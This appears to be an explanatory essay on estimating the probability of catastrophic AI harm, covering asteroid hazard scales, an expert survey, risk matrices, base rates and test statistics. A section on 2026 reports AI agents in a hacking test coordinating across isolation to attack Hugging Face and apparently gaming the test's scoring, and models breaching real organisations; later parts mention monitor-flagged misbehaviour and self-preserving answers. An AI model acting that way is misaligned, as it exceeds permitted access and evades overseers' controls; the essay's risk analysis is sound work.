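Astronomers have two ways of combining the probability and severity of an asteroid impact into one number. One, the Torino scale, runs from 0 to 10 and is meant for the public. According to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*, a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, and astronomers revised it in 2005 to make it easier to understand.

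*The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* assigns an asteroid a level based on its probability of hitting Earth and the energy it would release. The three highest levels all mean a certain collision, so they differ only in severity. NASA reserves level 9 for regional devastation, which happens once in 10,000 to 100,000 years on average, and level 10 for a global climatic catastrophe, which is rarer. Below those three levels, a change in either probability or energy can move an asteroid up or down. The levels are broad enough that the asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 while its impact probability tripled.

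The Torino level also leaves out the date of the possible impact. Specialists therefore use the Palermo scale, which a group including Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed in 2002. It compares a particular impact with the background, meaning the chance that any asteroid of at least the same energy hits Earth before then. The score is

PS = log₁₀[*P* / (*f* × *T*)], with *f* = 0.03 × *E*^−0.8,

where *P* is the probability of impact, *T* the number of years until it, *E* the energy in megatons and *f* the yearly background rate. A score of 0 means that the impact is as likely as the background, −2 means that it is a hundredth as likely, and +1 means ten times as likely.

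On 18 February 2025, 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth 7.84 years later. An asteroid 60 metres across with the density and speed assumed above would release about 10 megatons. The background rate is then 0.03 × 10^−0.8, or about 0.00475 a year, and

PS = log₁₀[0.031 / (0.00475 × 7.84)] = log₁₀(0.83) ≈ −0.08.

At its peak, the estimated probability of an impact by this one asteroid was therefore nearly as high as the probability of a similar-sized impact by some other asteroid over the same period.

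But the result depends heavily on the background rate. The formula implies an impact of at least 10 megatons every 210 years, whereas Farnocchia's figure for asteroids of this size is about one in 5,000 years. With his figure, the score would be log₁₀[0.031 / (0.0002 × 7.84)], or about +1.3, and an impact by this asteroid would have been about 20 times as likely as a background impact over the same period. The formula still works for ranking asteroids of similar size, but for small asteroids a score of zero does not mean that the risk equals the true background risk.

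The formula also gives severity slightly less weight than an expected-loss calculation would. Multiplying the probability by ten adds 1 to the score, while multiplying the energy by ten adds only 0.8. An asteroid with ten times the energy and a tenth of the probability of another would have the same expected energy but score 0.2 lower.

A Palermo scale for AI would need a background rate of catastrophes as severe as the one in question. Asteroid impacts could account for part of that rate, but wars and pandemics would probably account for more, and nobody has a good estimate of how often the worst of those occur.

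### What experts mean by a catastrophe

Surveys of AI experts also need a common measure of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. This is the MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland survey that Scribner charted. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

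For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
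| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

A loss of $50 billion does not fit any level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but people testing the survey pointed out that some of the harms already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

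The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column assumes "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophic harm, no new precautions (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, with precautions |
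|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The figure for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the danger behind most p(doom) estimates, fell from about 17% to 9% with precautions. The figure remained at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment.

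The averages hide differences in how likely the worst outcomes are. Dangerous capabilities and competition both average 3.49, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to cause catastrophe. Averaging also treats every step on the scale of 1 to 5 as equal, even though moving from level 2 to level 3 can mean a single death and moving from level 4 to level 5 can mean billions.

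The percentages are even harder to interpret because any one of several outcomes counts as catastrophic harm, including a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global loss of privacy. Under the instructions MIT FutureTech published, experts were to use the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible, so one catastrophic entry in any of the ten areas was enough for that rating.

For two events A and B,

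P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose one expert expects a 20% chance of a cyberattack that costs over $100 billion but kills few people, and a 1% chance of a biological weapon that kills over a million. Another expert swaps the two figures. If the two events can't both happen, both experts put the chance of one or the other at 21%, although one thinks mass death is 20 times as likely as the other does. The survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is compatible with either view. The experts' average probability of a million deaths from these causes could be anywhere from zero to 21%.

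The thresholds also differ greatly in severity. If $100 billion and a million deaths were equally bad, each death would count as a loss of $100,000. Spread over everyone alive, a loss of $100 billion is about $12 a person. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The top level also has no upper limit, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is compatible with anything from financial losses and no deaths to 1.7 billion expected deaths, if every catastrophe caused human extinction.

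The results cannot be added up to give an overall probability, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies could make either more likely. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but this calculation does not apply to overlapping risks. The survey did not ask for an overall probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring one.

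A broad definition of "catastrophic" made sense because the researchers wanted to compare 24 very different risks, some of which might do enormous damage without killing anyone, and asking about each kind of harm separately would have made a long survey much longer. The results are useful for deciding which risks deserve attention first, but they are a poor guide to how many people AI might kill. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* leads with the result for 18 risks and gives the definition only further down, so a hurried reader could easily take "catastrophic" to mean mass death.

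The figures are also only as reliable as the experts' judgement. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The intervals in the table show how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts, so a mistake shared by all of the experts would not make them wider.

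### Risk matrices

Many organisations put judgements like these into a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually from green for low risk to red for high. The Torino scale divides probability and energy in a similar way. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published an influential critique of such grids, and the levels in the Delphi survey can illustrate his main objections.

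A single cell of a risk matrix can hold very different risks. For example, one cell covers severe harm, roughly 100 to 1 million deaths, with a probability between 10% and 50%. A 10% chance of 100 deaths, with an expected loss of 10 lives, therefore gets the same colour as a 50% chance of a million deaths, with an expected loss of 500,000.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. An 11% chance of 150 deaths falls in the same cell as before. A 9% chance of 900,000 deaths falls in the band below, because its probability is under 10%, so it gets the same colour or a milder one. Yet its expected loss is 81,000 deaths, compared with 16.5 for the first risk. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when likely harms tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Harms from asteroids follow that pattern, and harms from AI may well too.

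Cox also objected that assessors have to choose a single level for a harm whose severity is uncertain. If an AI system has a 60% chance of causing minor harm and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, one assessor might enter the typical outcome and another the worst case, and both would have followed the instructions. The Delphi survey avoided this problem by letting experts spread their points over all five levels.

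A risk matrix is quick to fill in and can distinguish a trivial risk from an enormous one, which is sometimes all an organisation needs. An exceedance curve takes more work, but it shows the probability of harm at or above each level of severity, so the organisation doesn't have to assign the risk to a single cell.

### Whether extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths

So far, the death of all 8 billion people has counted as 80 million times as bad as the death of 100. Philosophers dispute whether that is enough. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, which today would mean 7.9 billion deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, even though the second kills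 only 80 million more people, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants.

That difference depends on how many descendants there would be. If humanity lasted another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, 100 trillion people would be born. Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points would then save 100 billion expected lives instead of 8 million.

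One objection is that people who are never born lose nothing, because they never exist to be worse off. On this view extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die, and the right count of victims is 8 billion. Parfit's side can reply that most of us think it wrong to create a child who would only suffer, so the lives of possible people must count for something. But a critic can accept that and still deny that an unlived happy life is a loss.

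The figure of a million years is also a guess. If humanity faced a constant 0.1% chance of extinction every year from other causes, it would last 1,000 years on average. About 100 billion people would be born in that time, which is 12 times the present population, compared with 12,500 times over a million years.

Very large numbers cause a further problem. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in a trillion would save 100 expected lives, and so would count for more than an action certain to rescue 99 people from a fire. Nobody could tell whether an action had such a small effect on the probability of extinction. Someone who finds it absurd to rank the first action higher might limit how much future people count, or refuse to act on probabilities that small.

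Others think extinction is worse than its death toll alone would suggest, for reasons that don't depend on how many descendants are lost. It would end every language, science and family line, and nobody would be left to repair the mistake. A similar argument applies to a permanent loss of control to AI, because if most people survived, the death toll would leave out much of the harm.

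## Estimates from past events

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, but this record only rules out probabilities so high that one would almost certainly have happened by now. How much it rules out depends on how long the record is and how closely the future resembles the past.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, whatever happened in other years. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually place the upper bound at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and call it a 95% bound. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

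*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Ruling out yearly probabilities above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

People have used chatbots widely for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. With *n* = 4, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53% a year. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 75%, but it is accurate only for long records.) Such a short record rules out very little, since even a yearly probability of 50% would produce four years without a catastrophe one time in 16.

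An upper bound is not a best estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives one. Before seeing any data, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without a catastrophe, weight each value by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that it would have produced such a record. The weighted average is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

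with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Four years give 1/6, or 17% for the coming year.

Hardly anyone would accept this as a forecast. The same method puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 67%. Most of that figure comes from the starting assumption, under which the first year of chatbots had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1. It changes the rule to 1/(2*n* + 2) and the estimate for the coming year to 10%.

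Four years without a catastrophe also do little to settle the dispute between Hubinger and Huang. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the rate is constant, which gives a 96% chance of no catastrophe in four years. At a rate of zero, that chance is 100%. Someone who found the two rates equally credible in 2022 should now put them at 49% and 51%.

Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so there are no years with superintelligence to count (*n* = 0). The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 100%, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, its value before any observations.

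### The survival of the human species

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that fact to limit the yearly probability of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has identified. If the extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). They ruled out rates that would make humanity's survival so far less than a one-in-a-million event. Setting e^(−200,000*μ*) = 10^−6 gives

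*μ* = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^−5,

or about 1 in 14,000 a year. With a cut-off of one in ten instead of one in a million, the bound is 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

A species' record of survival is limited evidence about its risk of extinction, because nobody can study a record that ended in their own species' extinction. Researchers call this an observation selection effect. If extinction were very likely and a few species survived by luck for long enough to develop science, their scientists would still look back on an unbroken record of survival.

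Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how badly this could mislead us. In their simplest model, a species becomes able to study its own past through a chance development that is equally likely in any year. Suppose this development takes a million years on average, but extinction typically comes after 1,000. Most such species die out before developing science, and the few that develop it do so unusually early, so their scientists find a record of only about 1,000 years. Scientists who find a 200,000-year record therefore still have good evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, the strict bound on that rate rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 per 100,000 years, however slowly science tends to develop.

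The bound fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to study its past would then have a record at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bound also agrees with evidence that depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

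The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons show how much risk a new technology could add. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If, for illustration, one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the probability of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strict bound on natural causes. Similarly, we cannot infer from 200,000 years of survival whether AI is safe, because people have used chatbots widely for only four of those years.

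The survivor problem also affects those four years, though mainly for estimates of extinction. If AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would be here to count the years, whereas survivors could have recorded a disaster that killed 15% of humanity. Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence against a high probability of extinction, but four years of survival would be weak evidence at most.

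### Choosing comparable cases

Catastrophes from any cause have a base rate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. If the threshold is raised to 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2% a year. That is about one event in five centuries, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. AI caused none of these events and did not exist for most of the period.

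To estimate a base rate for AI catastrophe, an analyst needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, can use the accidents of similar drivers in the same city. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an AI catastrophe has no reference class. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* similarly argues that past events can't be used to quantify the probability of the most severe catastrophes in general, because none has ever happened.

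Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, still tried several imperfect reference classes. He wanted a starting point for estimating the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than people would cause human extinction. The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years after such AGI arrives.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
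|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable species | share that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past technologies that looked threatening | chance of extinction, given that none has caused it | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0–0.5% | 0.07% |
| Other claimed extinction threats | estimated chance of extinction from each | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

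The 0.5% figure for AI systems is his highest yearly estimate scaled to fifty years. His published fifty-year figure is 0.104%, which looks like a mistake because it is the same as his ten-year figure.

The average for species is more than 1,200 times the average for other extinction threats. The method of combining the classes also matters a great deal. An ordinary weighted average of all Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates is about 4%, while a geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, is 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is about 0.3%. Freitas-Groff concludes that a reasonable starting probability of extinction by 2070 is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

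He gives the most weight to the effects of new intelligent species on other species. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average per great ape species is about 6%. The average across 450 primate species is 0.1%. The estimate from the same extinctions is therefore 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on which animals count as a new intelligent species.

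The comparison is somewhat persuasive because many arguments about dangerous AI concern intelligence in general and should apply to animals too. But greater intelligence alone has rarely been enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People also design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans evolved. The timescale is also a problem, because the megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to the assumptions that AI, which computes much faster, could and could not do as much in fifty years.

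In a discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested other human species, all now extinct, as a closer comparison because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same resources. Freitas-Groff liked the idea but found the base rate very unclear. Researchers would need to know how many of those species our ancestors wiped out and how many died out for other reasons.

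AI belongs more obviously among past technologies, but none of them has caused extinction, so this estimate is also calculated from zero events. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys rule, 1/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of inventions that might reasonably have frightened people at the time. About 7 such inventions gives 6.3%, and about 81 gives 0.6%, so the result depends almost entirely on how readily the person counting judges an invention to have been frightening. He suggests treating the estimate as an upper limit, since it ignores everything else we know about human survival.

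Most other claimed extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, have very low estimated probabilities, which is some reason for caution about any new claim. But Freitas-Groff could include only threats with some empirical estimate, which favours well-understood natural hazards over new technologies. He also expects a comparison with these threats to give too low a figure for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident, and an AI system pursuing a goal might be more likely than an asteroid to do so.

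For loss of control, he measured what share of resources more capable species, governments and companies hold, and how often major inventions transformed society. His averages were 16–26%. These are not probabilities of an AI takeover, because a 20% share of the world's resources is different from a 20% chance of holding all of them.

Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that readers can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. That is useful, but it doesn't measure the risk, because the historical record can't show which comparison is right. Someone who starts near 0.005% is treating AI as one more claimed threat, while someone who starts near 7% expects it to affect people roughly as people have affected other animals.

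### From small events to large ones

An analyst can sometimes estimate how often large events happen from a record of smaller ones, as astronomers do for asteroids. Earthquakes are another example. Worldwide, there are about 15 a year of at least magnitude 7 and one a year of at least magnitude 8. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each additional point of magnitude, one of at least magnitude 9 should happen about once a decade. There were five between 1950 and 2025, or one every 15 years, so the extrapolation is roughly right.

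Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the frequency of smaller ones because earthquakes of different sizes come from the same process, and thousands have been recorded. But the pattern has a limit. Extending it to magnitude 10 would predict one such earthquake every century, and no known fault is long enough to produce one. Estimates are also less reliable when the record is poor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates of how often volcanoes eject at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one of every 17,000 years and the other of every 1.1 million years.

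The record for AI is far thinner. Suppose that deaths from AI incidents followed a power law, so that the share of incidents killing at least *x* people was proportional to *x*^−*α*. If an analyst had ten incidents and estimated *α* at 0.75, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.2. A toll of 8 billion, or everyone, is 80 million times a toll of 100. Among incidents killing at least 100 people, the share that killed everyone would therefore be anywhere from 1 in 240 to 1 in 3 billion. Both figures also depend on the power law holding far beyond any incident on record.

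Freitas-Groff attempted this calculation with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. He thought the most reasonable count of fatal AI incidents was fewer than ten. He fitted several standard distributions to the data, and none passed a statistical test of fit. Normal distributions, which have thin tails, gave a yearly probability of zero for 8 billion deaths. A Pareto distribution, which follows a power law, gave 1 in 43,000 when he counted only people AI had killed directly, and about 1 in 10,000 when he also counted indirect deaths and victims of repression. He warns readers to treat all these figures with great scepticism.

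There is also no obvious number to divide the reported incidents by to get a rate. Freitas-Groff looked at "critical" incidents, which kill or nearly kill many people or seriously disrupt a country's interests. About 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had one on record, compared with 11% of major AI companies. Neither figure accounts for how much people used the companies' systems.

A record of AI incidents could support extrapolation only if it had a consistent definition of an incident, an estimate of how many incidents go unreported, and a measure of how much people use AI. It would also need to contain incidents of many sizes with the same underlying cause, but a chatbot's bad medical advice and an AI takeover may have different causes. Even a good record could go out of date quickly, because a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

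Estimates for other hazards share this weakness. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They rate simple models based on historical data as low in rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but high in accessibility, since a small research group can apply them with few resources. Two estimates of the danger from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model and differed by a factor of over ten million. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion. They still think historical estimates can serve as priors. That seems a fair use of Freitas-Groff's figures too, as long as readers keep their wide range in mind.

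### The agent intrusions of 2026

A record can contain useful evidence even if the catastrophe never happened. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to count near misses as well. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, and someone who looked only at impacts would probably underestimate the danger. Counting asteroids that pass close to Earth gives a better estimate because astronomers can use the number of passes to estimate the number of impacts. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so for every 3,600 asteroids (60 squared) that come within the Moon's distance, about one should hit Earth, or somewhat more once gravity is included.

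In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged messages and nearly 700 joined the attack, according to an investigation by the testing organisation METR (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

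These intrusions are near misses in the sense that agents have now attacked outside systems without permission, which is one step in many accounts of an AI takeover. Anyone who considered that step almost impossible should raise their estimate of catastrophe. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone thought two views equally likely. On the first, agents readily break rules to reach a goal, intrusions like these had an 80% chance of happening by now, and catastrophe has a 10% chance over the next decade. On the second, agents rarely break rules, and the two chances are 20% and 1%. After the intrusions, this person should be 80% confident in the first view, and their probability of catastrophe should rise from 5.5% to 8.2%. Someone who already expected such intrusions has much less reason to change their estimate.

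The intrusions support only the move from 50% to 80%, and how far they support it depends on how likely they were under each view. They provide no evidence for the 10% and the 1%, because nobody knows what share of intrusions would lead to a catastrophe. Geometry gives a factor for converting asteroid passes into expected impacts, but there is no such factor for intrusions. A hundred intrusions without a catastrophe would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of them lead to one. At a hundred intrusions a year, that bound would still allow a 95% chance of catastrophe every year.

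The intrusions also don't provide a rate for ordinary use, because the agents were taking part in hacking tests. Unlike the rate of asteroid impacts, the rate of intrusions can change because companies respond to near misses. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the fixes work, the intrusions of 2026 will overstate how often later systems break out. If later systems are better at hiding what they do, a fall in recorded intrusions could be just as misleading.

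## Estimates from tests of AI models

Companies and governments can put an AI model in the same risky situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves, rather than waiting for near misses. This gives a frequency with a margin of error, but turning that frequency into a probability of harm takes several more steps.

### From a test result to a probability of harm

Four quantities connect a test to a probability of harm:

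- *t*, how often the model shows a dangerous behaviour in the test
- *u*, how often it shows that behaviour in ordinary use
- *N*, how many times people use the model in the period
- *h*, the chance that the behaviour causes the harm in question when it occurs.

If the uses are independent, the probability of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − *uh*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Nuh*).

The test measures *t*, which isn't in the formula and is useful only as evidence about *u*. Companies know *N* from their own records. Nobody has measured *h* for the most severe harms, because researchers would have to watch the behaviour cause those harms.

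OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes an attempt to approximate *u*. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding tool, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results at severity 3 or higher, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That is 0.063% of tasks, with a 95% interval of about 0.04–0.09%.

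At this rate, the model would misbehave seriously about 630 times in a million such tasks. The probability of at least one disaster would be 6% if one in 10,000 of those cases led to a disaster, and 99.8% if one in 100 did. These two values of *h* are invented, and OpenAI's simulation provides no basis for choosing between them. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so *u* is also uncertain outside the company.

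Many tests are much harder than ordinary use because developers build them from cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns repeatedly that error rates on such tests don't represent normal traffic. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure rate as an average over all the situations a system meets, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, if a model misbehaves in 30% of runs in one situation that makes up one in 10,000 uses, and never in any other, then *u* is 0.003%. Putting 30% into the formula would overstate the frequency by a factor of 10,000. Simulations can also understate failures, because both the simulated system and its simulated surroundings differ from the real ones (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

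Other tests measure what a model can do when asked, rather than what it tends to do. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished of the hardest simulated network attack devised by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 76% under those conditions, which included a setup error that gave the model a head start. But the result does not indicate how many criminals will try such an attack, or how many will get past the model's safeguards and the defenders of a real network.

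### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

If nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, by the same calculation as for years without a catastrophe. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, an assessor therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
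|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing could not support claims of such low failure rates for software.

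They also gave a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After a period *T* without failures, the chance of getting through a further period *S* is

*T* / (*T* + *S*).

When *S* equals *T*, the chance is one half, so a model that has passed 10,000 trials without a failure has an even chance of passing the next 10,000. Its chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure is about 1 in 100,000. The rule gives too low a chance for a system that engineers understand well, since they have other reasons to expect it to work. It suits AI models better, because nobody can yet derive a model's failure rate from its design.

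Self-driving cars present the same difficulty with a more common kind of failure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10^−8)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

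Developers of language models have an advantage over carmakers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three million short replies are affordable, but long tasks can be far more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs in AISI's network simulation had a median cost of $429, according to Mathur, so 3 million runs at that price would cost about $1.3 billion. A developer would also have to repeat the trials for each new model. The bound holds only if the trials resemble actual use, since a model's performance on three million easy questions is very weak evidence of how it would handle a hard one.

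### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each trial. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 harmless replies and then a dangerous one. Two queries that both passed a test may therefore have very different chances of failing later. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, *p*, for each query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by sampling many replies. They then look at how *p* rises among the queries most likely to fail.

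The procedure has three steps. First, they convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the small probabilities. Second, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions. Third, they extend the line. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score to expect from the worst of *n* queries,

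ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*,

which they convert back to a probability.

The line implies that −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% each have at least a 1 in 160,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1 in 3,000 chance. Then −ln *p* falls from about 12 to 8, or by a third. If it falls by a third twice more, the worst of 100,000 queries has about a 1 in 35 chance of producing a dangerous reply. A test of the same 1,000 queries that recorded only whether each reply was dangerous would probably have found no dangerous replies.

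Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 computer-written queries for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

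They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions as its instructions varied. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can be tolerable when the alternative is a test with no failures and no forecast. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when criminals learn from refusals or customers find new uses for the model. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked. Even a perfect forecast would supply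 only *u*, not *h*.

### Attacks on simulated targets

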